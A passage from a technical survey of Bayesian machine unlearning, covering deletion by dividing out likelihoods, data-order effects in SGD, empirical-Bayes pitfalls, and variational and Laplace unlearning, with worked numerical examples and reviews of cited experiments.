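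In one simulation, network delays average 5 in normal operation and 50 during failures, which produce a quarter of the delays. The ordinary model estimates an average of 18 with little uncertainty, while the reweighted model estimates 5 and gives the failures weights close to zero. On a million film ratings from about 6,000 users, reweighting raises the average log-likelihood of held-out data from −1.68 to −1.53. It gives lower weights to a few enthusiasts who watch films of every kind, whose records do not help to show which films go together.

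If the weights have independent priors, we can average over each one separately. With the Gamma prior above, each item multiplies the belief about θ by (1 − log p(x_i | θ))^(−2). The method is therefore a generalized posterior with a loss that grows slowly for unlikely items, and it is sequentially coherent. To delete an item exactly, the learner divides by this factor. If the item is an outlier, dividing by the ordinary likelihood would remove more influence than it had. Wang and colleagues also try a prior that makes the weights add up to the number of items. Under that prior, deleting one item changes the weights of the others, so item-by-item division no longer works.

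As with the uncorrected power prior, the inferred weights can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the units of measurement. For example, if a delay has a probability density of 0.5 per second, measuring it in milliseconds changes the density to 0.0005 per millisecond and lowers the delay's weight under the Gamma prior from 0.59 to 0.12.

A low weight shows only that an item fits the model poorly, and the model may be at fault. Wang and colleagues simulate a study of colour blindness in which family history matters much more for men than for women, but the data do not record sex. The reweighted model recovers the effect for men, the larger group, by reducing the influence of the women's records, although those records are accurate. Adding sex to the model would be better than reweighting or deleting the women's records.

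Bad data can also fit well. In the coin example, the stuck sensor's five heads agree with the majority of the tosses, so reweighting reduces the influence of the tails. With a flat prior on θ and the Gamma prior on the weights, the reweighted posterior for θ peaks at 0.86, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary posterior and 0.6 for the leave-data-out posterior. A learner who knows that the sensor was stuck should therefore delete its records.

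## Conditions a training procedure must meet

All the deletion rules so far start from a belief about θ. Training a neural network, however, gives the developer only a single value of θ, which an optimizer found by lowering a loss in many small steps. To divide out the forget set, the developer must interpret that value as part of a posterior. The forget set must also have contributed one identifiable factor to this posterior and affected nothing else, because division removes only that factor.

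### Training as a Gaussian approximation

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, interpret many training algorithms as approximations to Bayesian inference. They start from the objective that the generalized posterior minimizes, the average loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. If w = 1 and the prior is proportional to exp(−R(θ)), this objective equals, up to a constant,

E_q[ℓ(θ, D) + R(θ)] − H(q)

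Here R(θ) is a regularizer, a penalty on extreme parameter values, and H(q) = −E_q[log q(θ)] is the entropy of q, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. Ordinary training optimizes a single value of θ to minimize ℓ(θ, D) + R(θ), with no entropy term.

Two approximations lead from the Bayesian objective to ordinary training. If we allow only Gaussians with a fixed covariance, the entropy is constant and only the mean m can change. If we then replace the average loss under q with the loss at m, gradient descent on m is ordinary gradient descent. Estimating each gradient from a small random batch of examples gives stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard way to train neural networks. Letting the covariance vary leads to Newton's method, and a diagonal covariance with further approximations leads to the optimizer Adam. Khan and Rue conclude that we can regard non-Bayesian solutions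 as "crude approximations" of Bayesian ones.

The fixed covariance causes trouble for deletion. In the earlier Gaussian example, ten measurements with mean 2 gave a posterior with variance 0.1. Gradient descent finds the mean but provides no information about the variance. Suppose the developer assumes a variance of 1 and deletes the three measurements with mean 4. The exponent becomes

−0.5(θ − 2)² + 1.5(θ − 4)²

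The result of this deletion grows without limit as θ moves away from zero, so it is not a probability distribution. The same deletion gave a valid posterior when the variance was correct. Khan and Rue point out that SGD gives no information about the covariance, and they estimate it with methods that also track the curvature of the loss.

In simple models, including that Gaussian example, their rule reaches the exact posterior by adding a fixed contribution from each item, so a developer can delete an item by subtracting its contribution. For a neural network, the best Gaussian approximation is still a sum of contributions from the prior and each item, but each contribution depends on the final solution. Removing an item changes the solution and therefore all the other contributions, so subtracting that item's contribution only approximately removes its influence.

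Some networks do not have a separate loss for each item. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) had to modify an image classifier before they could treat it as a Bayesian model. Its batch normalization layers rescale internal values using averages over the current batch, so the loss on one image depends on the other images in the batch. The researchers replaced these layers with ones that process each image independently. They also left out data augmentation, which randomly distorts the training images, because the resulting average loss has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. Developers can make the same changes, but only before training.

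### The order of the data

Sequential coherence requires that the order of the data not affect the result. Suppose a model has one parameter, starting at 0, and the loss for a target x is ½(θ − x)². With a step size of 0.5, each step of gradient descent moves the parameter halfway to the target. Training on the target 4 and then 0 moves the parameter to 2 and then to 1. In the reverse order, it stays at 0 and then moves to 2. Bayesian updating, with this loss as the negative log-likelihood and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, gives a posterior mean of 4/3 in either order.

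*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that a step of SGD is exactly a Bayesian update of a Gaussian with fixed covariance, in which each item contributes the factor exp(−η × g × θ), where η is the step size and g is the slope of the loss at the current parameter value. The difference arises because this factor depends on the parameter value when the model reaches the item, whereas a likelihood depends only on the item and θ. In our example, the target 4 contributes exp(2θ) in both orders, but the target 0 contributes exp(−θ) if it comes second and nothing if it comes first.

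Retraining on the target 0 alone leaves the parameter at 0. Dividing out the factor for 4 also gives 0 if the 4 came last, but it gives −1 if the 4 came first. In that case, the later step towards 0 occurred only because the 4 had moved the parameter, and dividing out the factor for 4 doesn't undo that step. Even a developer who had stored every gradient could therefore rely on this method only to remove the most recent step.

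Most developers have not stored the gradients. A common alternative is gradient ascent, which computes new gradients on the forget set and moves the final parameters uphill. One ascent step of size 0.5 on the target 4 moves the model at 1 to −0.5 and the model at 2 to 1. Neither reaches 0, and the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.5, with each further step multiplying it by 1.5.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a general version of this result for linear regression with more parameters than data points. They take two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders and apply gradient ascent to both, using the same forget set. The gap between the models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of ascent steps, so at most one of them can stay close to any given retrained model.

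Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen language models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other three datasets in the same order. The ideal result of unlearning the refusals is therefore the same for all four versions, a model fine-tuned only on the other three datasets. They unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two related methods, all of which compute gradients only on the refusals.

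The results depended heavily on the order of training. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest for the version that had learned the refusals last. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. In a separate test with six orders, unlearning one phrasing of an unsafe answer also suppressed another phrasing in only two of them.

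The one-parameter example shows the same slow unlearning of recent data. The model trained on the target 4 last is closer to it, so its gradient is smaller and it moves by 1 instead of 1.5. But this difference in starting point can't fully explain the language-model results, because some models with almost identical initial predictions also diverged during unlearning.

Smaller steps and repeated passes can reduce order dependence. If we repeat the two targets indefinitely with a step size of 0.5, the parameter at the end of each pass approaches 4/3 or 8/3, depending on the order. With a step size of 0.1, it approaches 1.89 or 2.11. If every step uses both targets together, order no longer matters and the parameter approaches 2. These changes work here because the total loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many, and the early data can affect which one training reaches. A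 method that has only the final parameters and gradients on the forget set cannot work for every training order, but Yu and colleagues do not rule out methods that use the retained data or prepare for deletion during training.

### Priors and settings chosen with the forget set

Division also leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior must not depend on the forget set. Montcho and colleagues define their prior using only information the learner had before seeing the data. Statisticians sometimes estimate the prior from the data instead, which is called empirical Bayes.

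Suppose the coin learner uses a prior worth ten tosses and sets its mean to the observed share of heads. With 14 heads in 20 tosses, the prior is Beta(7,3) and the posterior is Beta(21,9). Dividing five heads out of the posterior gives Beta(16,9), with a mean of 0.64. Training without those heads would have given an observed share of 9/15, a prior of Beta(6,4) and a posterior of Beta(15,10), with a mean of 0.6. Division leaves one head too many and one tail too few because the deleted tosses also influenced the prior.

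A learner who knows the retained counts can correct this by dividing out the old prior and multiplying by the new one. The learner can also avoid the problem from the start by treating the prior mean as another unknown with its own fixed prior. Dividing the joint posterior by the forget set's likelihood then corrects the beliefs about both unknowns.

Many neural network settings, or hyperparameters, raise the same issue. Weight decay, for example, pulls parameters towards zero and acts like a Gaussian prior, and developers often choose its strength by comparing several trained models. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* warns that empirical Bayes and tuning on a validation set can make unlearning harder, but does not test this. If the developer would have chosen the same value without the forget set, that value carries no influence from it. Confirming this may require repeating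 the comparison on the retained data, which takes at least as much computation as the retraining the developer hoped to avoid. It is easier to choose the settings beforehand, using data that nobody will ask to delete.

### Influence by other routes

A forget set can also affect which other data the model learns from. Suppose a developer has the values 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, and a filter keeps only those within 5 of the median. The median is 3, so the filter keeps 1, 2 and 3, and the model estimates their mean. If someone withdraws 1 and 2, dividing out their contribution leaves an estimate of 3. But the median of the remaining values is 10, so rerunning the filter would keep only 10 and 11 and give an estimate of 10.5. To correct the estimate, the developer needs the data the filter rejected as well as the data used for training.

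In early stopping, developers end training when the loss on a separate validation set begins to rise. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway to a training target of 4 at each step, reaching 2, 3 and then 3.5. If the only validation item is 2.2, training stops at 2, because 3 is further from 2.2. If the item is 3.1, training stops at 3. The item changes where training stops but never contributes a gradient, so it has no factor to divide out. If someone withdraws a validation item, the developer can choose the stopping point again using the remaining items, then return to an earlier saved version of the model or continue training.

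Synthetic data can carry influence from one model to another. Suppose the learner with all 20 tosses simulates 100 more, using its predicted probability of 0.682, and gets 68 heads. A new learner with a flat prior, trained only on the simulated tosses, ends with a mean of 0.676. Without the five heads from the stuck sensor, the first learner would have simulated about 59 heads, and the new learner's mean would have been 0.588. The five heads affected the new learner even though they were never in its data. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can transfer influence in the same way.

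Deleting all the simulated tosses would remove this influence, but it would also discard their information about the other 15 real tosses. A developer who knows where the simulated tosses came from can reweight them instead. Weighting each head by 0.588/0.682 and each tail by 0.412/0.318 turns 68 heads and 32 tails into about 59 heads and 41 tails. The developer needs the first model's predictions without the forget set to calculate these weights, so the deletion has to start with that model.

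### How closely trained networks resemble posterior samples

If training drew θ at random from the posterior, retraining without the data would draw it from the leave-data-out posterior. Early research on whether training does this gave mixed results. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) estimated how often SGD arrives at particular functions that fit the training data. It compared these frequencies with the functions' posterior probabilities, estimated using Gaussian processes, a tractable Bayesian model of functions. The two correlated strongly across a range of networks and datasets, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

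Izmailov and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, with approximations that need less computation. A single HMC sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so they used 512 specialized processors. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained networks, gave different predictive distributions from HMC. Their predictions were about as close to HMC's as those of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to stochastic gradient descent to sample from the posterior.

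HMC is an imperfect reference too. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that predictions from that study's separate HMC runs agreed on 90% of CIFAR-10 test images, but on fewer than 60% of items in some other datasets. A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), nevertheless treats these runs as the gold standard, and says that approximations that take less computation often differ substantially from them.

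According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD with small steps and small batches should resemble a Bayesian sampler. It approaches a tempered posterior, in which the data have more or less weight than Bayes' rule gives them. The derivation assumes that the covariance of the gradients changes slowly as the parameters move. The weight depends on the step size and batch size, and a developer would have to calculate it to know what power of the removed data's likelihood to divide by.

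Real networks do not meet the usual assumptions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that the noise in SGD varies with direction and position, and that a network's parameters can move in many directions without changing its loss. SGD can get stuck along those directions where a Bayesian learner would not.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, developed a theory that allows for these flat directions. They trained many small networks to separate two crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. They approximated the posterior with SGLD and found that it favoured a different cluster from SGD. After they adjusted the SGD frequencies for how easily training could reach each region, the KL divergence between the two distributions fell to 0.009. The agreement is close, but the adjustment includes a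 scale that they fitted to the SGD results, and the theory does not explicitly cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior. They show that SGD gives the wrong distribution within a region of low loss when the curvature differs between directions. They find it more plausible that training selects between regions in proportion to each region's prior probability. SGLD would sample correctly in principle, but they think it would need to run for an unrealistically long time.

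Even if SGD closely matched the posterior on the full data, deletion could still be inaccurate. Removing a few examples from a large dataset usually changes the posterior only slightly, so a small error in the approximation can be larger than the change the developer wants to make. These studies compare SGD with the posterior for the same training data, but do not test whether both change in the same way when some of the data are removed.

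A developer can repair a data-dependent prior, a filter or a synthetic dataset if the necessary records and retained data still exist. Records cannot turn an ordinary training run into a draw from the posterior, but the developer can construct a posterior around the finished network from the sum of the losses and their curvature there. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that sampling methods can recover useful information about the posterior near a trained network, although theory does not yet explain why. Within that region, the order of the data no longer matters, and dividing out the forget set's contribution makes sense. But the forget set may have helped determine which region the network reached, and dividing out its contribution within the region cannot reverse that.

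## Removing data from an approximate posterior

For most models, no one can compute the exact posterior, because normalizing it requires an integral over all the parameters. Developers instead use an approximation, q(θ | D). Nguyen and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a manageable family of distributions, such as the Gaussians, for the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence. A simpler method, the Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak. A developer can apply the division rule to either approximation, but deletion can turn a small error in the approximation into a large one.

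### The evidence upper bound

Variational inference can't compute the divergence from q to the posterior directly, since the posterior is unknown. It maximizes another quantity instead, the evidence lower bound:

L(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

This equals log p(D) − KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)). Since log p(D) does not depend on q, the q that maximizes L(q) is also the one closest to the posterior. ("Evidence" is a statistician's name for p(D).)

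The evidence upper bound, U(q), does the same job for deletion. If the data are conditionally independent given θ, Bayes' rule says that for every θ

log p(D_f | D_r) = log p(D_f | θ) + log p(θ | D_r) − log p(θ | D)

Adding and subtracting log q(θ) on the right, and averaging over q, gives

log p(D_f | D_r) = E_q[log p(D_f | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)) − KL(q ‖ p(θ | D_r))

The first two terms on the right make up U(q). The last divergence is never negative, so U(q) is never less than log p(D_f | D_r). The gap between them is the divergence from q to the leave-data-out posterior, so the developer can minimize that divergence by minimizing U(q), without using the retain set.

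For the deletion of five heads from Beta(15,7), the forgetting term, E_q[log p(D_f | θ)], and the retaining term, KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)), have these values:

| New belief | Forgetting term | Retaining term | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(15,7), nothing deleted | −1.97 | 0 | −1.97 |
| Beta(10,7), five heads deleted | −2.76 | 0.44 | −2.32 |
| Beta(5,7), ten heads deleted | −4.68 | 3.50 | −1.18 |

Optimising the forgetting term alone would mean deleting as much as possible. Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier unlearning methods had to prevent this by capping the loss on the deleted data or adding a separate penalty, whereas here the retaining term follows from the algebra. However, the developer does not know the minimum of U, log p(D_f | D_r), and so cannot tell from the value of U how much error remains.

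### Errors in the tails

If the full posterior were exact, minimizing U over a family of distributions would give the same belief as running variational inference again on the retain set. In practice the developer has to put q(θ | D) in its place, so the target becomes

q(θ | D) / p(D_f | θ), rescaled to total 1

Dividing by the likelihood changes the ratio between the approximate and exact densities only by a constant factor, which is the same at every θ. But it moves probability towards values of θ that fit the forget set badly, and these often lie in the tails of the full posterior. Suppose the exact posterior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the approximation has the right mean but a variance of 0.5. At θ = 3, the approximate density is about 64 times too low. This hardly matters before the deletion, but if the leave-data-out posterior is centred near 3, the error is now where that posterior's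 density is highest.

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons to expect an approximate posterior q to be inaccurate in its tails. First, minimizing KL(q ‖ p), where p is the exact posterior, penalizes q heavily for putting probability where p has almost none, but only weakly for putting almost none where p has more, so q is often too narrow. Second, developers usually fit q using random draws from q itself, and few of these land in the tails.

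An approximation can also be too wide in some directions. Suppose θ_1 and θ_2 have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and we have ten measurements of their sum, each with noise variance 1. Along the direction in which θ_1 and θ_2 rise together, the prior contributes a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1 and each measurement contributes 2, so the exact posterior has a precision of 21. The closest distribution that treats θ_1 and θ_2 as independent has a precision of 11 in every direction.

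Deleting six measurements subtracts 12 from each precision. The exact precision falls from 21 to 9, but the approximate one falls from 11 to −1. A negative precision means a negative variance, so the result is not a probability distribution. Its density grows without limit as θ_1 and θ_2 increase or decrease together, and U has no minimum.

With more parameters, deleting fewer measurements is enough to make the precision negative. For 100 parameters and 1,000 measurements of their sum, deleting 11 is enough. Approximate posteriors for neural networks commonly treat the parameters as independent, because a full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters.

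### Adjusted likelihood and reverse KL

Nguyen and colleagues propose two repairs. One is to leave the belief alone wherever q(θ | D) is small. They replace the likelihood of the forget set with an adjusted likelihood:

p_adj(D_f | θ) = p(D_f | θ) if q(θ | D) > λ × max q(θ | D), and 1 otherwise

Dividing by 1 has no effect, so λ sets how far into the tails the deletion extends. With λ = 1 the approximate posterior doesn't change, and with λ = 0 the developer divides everywhere. For a single Gaussian parameter, λ = 10^−9 limits the deletion to values within 6.4 standard deviations of the mean.

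The other repair reverses the KL divergence. If t(θ) is the rescaled quotient, the developer minimizes KL(t ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ t). Only one part of KL(t ‖ q) depends on q, and minimizing it amounts to maximizing

E_{q(θ | D)}[ log q(θ) / p(D_f | θ) ]

In practice, the developer draws values of θ from the old approximation, weights each by 1/p(D_f | θ), and fits the new belief to the weighted draws. If the new belief is Gaussian, its mean and covariance are the weighted mean and covariance of the draws. This direction of the divergence tends to make the result too wide rather than too narrow. It is also less affected by errors in the tails, because few draws come from there.

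The same property can hide a failure. In the two-parameter example, the quotient integrates to infinity, so the reverse KL is undefined. Yet any finite set of draws has a weighted mean and covariance, so a developer who looked only at these would not see that the deletion was impossible.

### Experiments with variational unlearning

Nguyen and colleagues judge each result by its distance from the belief that variational inference gives when it starts again with the retain set. In one experiment they fit a cubic curve with four unknown coefficients. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with correlations, but they deliberately used independent Gaussians. With no deletion, the KL divergence to the retrained belief is 0.117. After deletion it is:

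| λ | Upper bound | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0 | 266.68 | 0.016 |

Without the adjusted likelihood, minimizing the upper bound is over 2,000 times worse than doing nothing, much as one would expect from the two-parameter example. Reverse KL works best without the adjustment.

Deletion can still work well when the approximation has the wrong shape. In another test, the exact posterior is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 2, and deletion should leave only the one centred at 0. The approximation starts as a single wide Gaussian centred near 1. After deletion, the upper bound gives a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 1.00, and reverse KL does almost as well.

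The next experiment trains a classifier on two crescents of points, one blue and one yellow, then deletes mainly yellow points. With λ = 0, the upper bound makes the classifier label the region of the deleted points blue with high probability. Nguyen and colleagues call this catastrophic unlearning, where the model performs far worse than one retrained on the remaining data. Reverse KL avoids it. When they delete the entire yellow class, neither method does well. Reverse KL keeps the model usable partly because it stays close to the original belief, which also means it removes less of the data's influence.

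The banknote experiment shows how much the choice of approximating family matters. Nguyen and colleagues train a logistic regression with five parameters to recognize forged banknotes from four image measurements, then erase 412 of the 1,372 examples at random. The remaining 960 contain much the same information, so the predictions should barely change. With a Gaussian approximation, reverse KL produces a model about as far from the retrained one as the original was, and the upper bound gives useless results for small λ. Both methods work well with normalizing flows, which build flexible distributions by passing a simple one through a series of invertible transformations.

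The Fashion MNIST experiment erases 10,000 images at random from a set of 60,000 small images of clothing. It treats only the 650 weights in the network's last layer as uncertain and keeps the others fixed during both unlearning and retraining. The fixed weights could therefore still carry influence from the erased images, and comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one would not detect it.

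With λ at 10^−9 or above, neither method improves noticeably on the original model, probably because of the number of parameters. A typical draw from 650 independent Gaussians has a density about 10^−141 times the maximum, so a threshold of 10^−9 blocks the deletion almost everywhere. With λ = 0, reverse KL brings the predicted probabilities closer to those of the retrained model, while the upper bound moves them further away.

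The unlearned model picks the same class as the retrained model for 99.34% of 10,000 test images, and the same class as the original model for 99.22%. Wherever it agrees with the original, it also agrees with the retrained model. Unlearning therefore changed the classification of 12 images to match the retrained model. On another 66 images, the unlearned model disagrees with both. The original and retrained models may agree on many of those, in which case unlearning moved the classifications away from the retrained model's. We can't tell how many from the agreement rates alone.

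The largest experiment erases 100,000 of about two million flight records. The model summarizes the data with 50 uncertain variables. The KL divergence to the retrained belief is 4,344 before deletion. It falls to between 1,943 and 2,630 with the upper bound, depending on λ, and to between 367 and 455 with reverse KL. Even 367 is a large error, equivalent to the mean of each of the 50 variables being wrong by 3.8 standard deviations.

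The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, welcomed the approach but questioned whether it would scale. One noted that the test models took little compute to retrain, and found it worrying that Gaussian approximations struggled even on these. Another asked for theoretical guarantees for the upper bound and the choice of λ.

Errors can also accumulate if a developer deletes one user's data and then starts the next deletion from the result. Exact deletion gives the same posterior whether data is removed in steps or all at once, but this need not hold for approximate deletion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest keeping the original approximation and deleting all the requested data from it together. This avoids accumulated error, but the combined forget set grows with every request, and the methods perform worst on large or informative deletions.

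### Laplace unlearning

Variational inference is difficult to run on a whole neural network, so Rawat and colleagues tried the Laplace approximation in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*. Training the network as usual with weight decay gives the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior. The approximation uses these parameters as its mean and the curvature of the negative log-posterior at that point as its precision.

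To delete data, the developer finds the θ that maximizes

log q(θ | D) − log p(D_f | θ)

and subtracts the forget set's curvature at that point from the old precision. For the ten Gaussian measurements in the earlier example, this gives the exact answer.

The method can fail when the posterior isn't Gaussian, even if the approximation exactly matches the curvature at the peak. Rawat and colleagues give an example with a prior proportional to exp(−θ^4 + 1.5θ²) and two data points with likelihoods exp(−(θ + 1)²) and exp(−(θ − 1)²). The exact posterior is proportional to exp(−θ^4 − 0.5θ²). It peaks at 0, where θ^4 has no curvature, so the Laplace approximation is proportional to exp(−0.5θ²), with a precision of 1. Each likelihood has a precision of 2, so dividing either one out leaves a precision of −1, and the quotient grows without limit in both directions.

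Without the second data point, the exact posterior is still a valid distribution. It is proportional to exp(−θ^4 + 0.5θ² − 2θ), which has a single peak near −0.9. The θ^4 term keeps its integral finite, but the Laplace approximation had discarded that term. Before the deletion, the two data points supplied enough curvature to make up for the missing term.

Rawat and colleagues tested Laplace and variational unlearning on a small network with 50 hidden units. They trained it on 300 noisy points from a sine wave, then deleted the 200 in the middle, leaving two clusters of 50. This is a harder test than deleting points at random, because the remaining data contain little information about the gap. In the gap, a network retrained on the two clusters gives different predictions and wider error bars than the original network.

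Laplace unlearning moved the predictions only slightly but widened the error bars in the gap. Variational unlearning moved the predictions more, but they remained overconfident, and in some settings they missed one of the retained clusters. Rawat and colleagues plot these results but give no numerical score, so it is hard to say how closely either method matched the retrained network.

Both methods were very sensitive to their settings. For the Laplace method, this is a weight on log q(θ | D), the term that keeps the parameters near their old values. The division rule requires a weight of 1. A weight of 2 gives the same peak as removing half the forget set's influence, and a weight of 0.5 gives the same peak as removing it twice. A developer who adjusts the weight until the result looks reasonable is therefore also changing how much influence is removed, and without the retrained model, they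 have no obvious way to tell which weight compensates for the errors in the approximation.

Much of the instability comes from the forgetting term, which has no lower limit. A flexible network can assign almost zero probability to the deleted data, although a retrained network would seldom do so. Rawat and colleagues suggest instead making the network as uncertain as possible about the deleted items. That would be more stable, but it would no longer aim to match the retrained model.

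### A bound on test loss

Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, offer another reason to minimize the evidence upper bound. PAC-Bayesian theory gives upper limits on a model's average loss on new data. These limits hold with high probability over the choice of training data, and usually consist of a training loss plus a KL divergence from a reference distribution. Jose and Simeone use the full-data posterior as the reference. If the forget set has m items, then with probability at least 1 − δ

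average test loss ≤ U/m + log(ξ/δ)/m

The test loss here is the negative log-likelihood of new data, and ξ is a constant that does not depend on the unlearning method. Minimizing U therefore minimizes an upper bound on the unlearned model's test loss.

It is odd that this limit falls when the model predicts the forget set worse. The theorem assumes that the forget set is a random selection from the training data, so a model that predicts it badly would normally predict new data badly too. The explanation lies in ξ, which is the average, under the original posterior, of

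exp(m × (test loss + average loss on the forget set))

The logarithm of this average, divided by m, is at least the sum of the original model's expected test loss and forget-set loss. This sum need not shrink as data accumulate, whereas the exponent in a typical PAC-Bayesian bound contains the difference between the test loss and the training loss, which tends to shrink.

Jose and Simeone do not try to bound ξ. Their result connects variational unlearning with a wider theory and explains the form of its objective, but it gives no practical assurance that the unlearned model will predict well. It also does not measure how close that model is to the retrained one. They define certified unlearning as keeping the KL divergence to the retrained model's distribution below a chosen limit, and a low value of U does not show that the divergence is below that limit.

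They also propose, but do not test, training a single procedure that could unlearn any forget set from any trained model, so that developers would not have to repeat the optimization for each request.

### Storing what each item contributed

A developer can avoid some of these failures by recording how each dataset changed the approximation. In *Bayesian Variational Federated Learning and Unlearning in Decentralized Networks* (2021), several agents train a shared model without pooling their data. Each agent stores an approximate likelihood for its own data, in the same family as the shared belief. To remove an agent's data, the system subtracts the parameters of that approximate likelihood from those of the shared belief, so it removes what it added instead of the exact likelihood.

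This avoids the negative precision in the two-parameter example. Each measurement added 1 to the precision of the independent approximation for each parameter. Subtracting six stored factors lowers the precision from 11 to 5, the same value that variational inference gives for the remaining four measurements.

The mean is still slightly wrong after deletion. If every measurement was 1, deletion changes the approximate mean of each parameter from 0.476 to 0.419, while retraining gives 0.444. The error arises because the stored factors for the four retained measurements still depend on a solution that the deleted ones helped to determine. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (Khan, 2025) derives the missing correction, which requires the retained data.

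*Forget-SVGD* (2021) represents the belief by a set of points, called particles, so the belief need not be Gaussian. The agents whose data the system must forget move the particles to reduce the variational unlearning objective.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (Panda, M S and colleagues, 2025) applies the variational objective to much larger models, to stop image generators from producing unwanted content. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. The method raises the model's denoising error on the forget set and penalizes changes to the parameters, more heavily for those that are less uncertain under the approximate posterior. It needs only the forget set and the trained model, and the paper also applies it to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

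For a model that generates handwritten digits, one pass over the forget set reduces the number of generated 1s by 75% and gives a score of 14.4 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. Five passes eliminate the 1s, but the score worsens to 218.8. Panda and colleagues attribute this decline in quality to the unbounded forgetting term, which also affected the earlier experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retained images reduces the 1s by 90% with a score of 5.9, so the new method is mainly useful when those images are unavailable.

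The connection with the leave-data-out posterior is also weaker than in the original method. A diffusion model's exact likelihood is hard to compute, so Panda and colleagues replace it with a lower bound. Training normally maximizes this bound, which pushes the likelihood up, but unlearning minimizes it, and the likelihood can stay high while the bound falls. A low value of their objective therefore doesn't show that the new belief is close to its target. They measure how many unwanted images remain and how good the others look, but don't compare the model's parameters or predictions with those of a model retrained from scratch. They also acknowledge that their assumption of independent Gaussian parameters may not hold.

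Other researchers have improved the curvature calculations used in methods like Laplace unlearning. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) warns that standard methods accumulate errors over successive deletions, and it adds a positive constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. This stabilizes the calculation but doesn't recover missing information. In the two-parameter example, adding 2 would change the precision from −1 to 1, which is valid but far from the correct value of 9. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) estimates the curvature of the retained data's loss without access to that data, and reports that performance declines as the forget set grows. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) uses approximate curvature in language models, but it aims to suppress a kind of output that the forget set represents.

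A more reliable solution is to choose a model whose posterior can be computed exactly. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) keeps a large pretrained network fixed and trains only a linear layer on top of it, using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the coefficients. The posterior depends on the data only through two matrices of sums. Subtracting an item's contribution from these sums gives exactly the posterior that retraining the layer without the item would give, so the KL divergence between the two is zero. Deletion leaves the prior's precision in place, so removing items that were really in the data cannot produce a negative variance. The guarantee covers only the last layer, so if the deleted data also helped to train the fixed network, their influence there remains.

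Two other papers extend exact deletion to generalized posteriors, which they call Gibbs algorithms. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that a developer can recover the retain set's posterior by training on the forget set alone, with the current posterior as the reference and a suitable weight on the loss. This agrees with the deletion rule of Montcho and colleagues. *A Unified Framework for Training-Dataset Aggregation and Exact Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows how a server can do this for several clients without collecting their datasets. Both results assume the current posterior is exact, so they do not help with errors from variational inference.

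Montcho and colleagues also propose approximate deletion for possibility functions, which represent beliefs and have a maximum of 1. If f is the approximate function and h is the exact one, they measure error by the largest value of log(f(θ)/h(θ)) or by the largest value of log(h(θ)/f(θ)). Neither measure is sufficient alone. The first is zero, a perfect score, for an overconfident approximation that has the right peak and never exceeds h. The second is zero for complete ignorance, where f is 1 everywhere, because h never exceeds 1. Montcho and colleagues show that only the exact function is optimal under both measures, so a developer would have to check both.

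For ordinary posteriors, they expect a more accurate starting approximation to give a more accurate deletion, which fits the banknote results. For a whole neural network, no one yet knows how to get an approximation that is reliably accurate in the tails. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) does without one by fine-tuning the network with added noise. Unlike variational and Laplace unlearning, it provides a formal unlearning guarantee even when the loss function is not smooth.

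## Estimating a deletion from samples and gradients

A developer can also represent a posterior by many parameter values drawn from it at random. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of algorithms that includes HMC and SGLD, produces these draws without computing the normalizing integral. To delete data, the developer can reweight the draws or use gradients to estimate how far the posterior would move.

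### Weighting draws by the inverse likelihood

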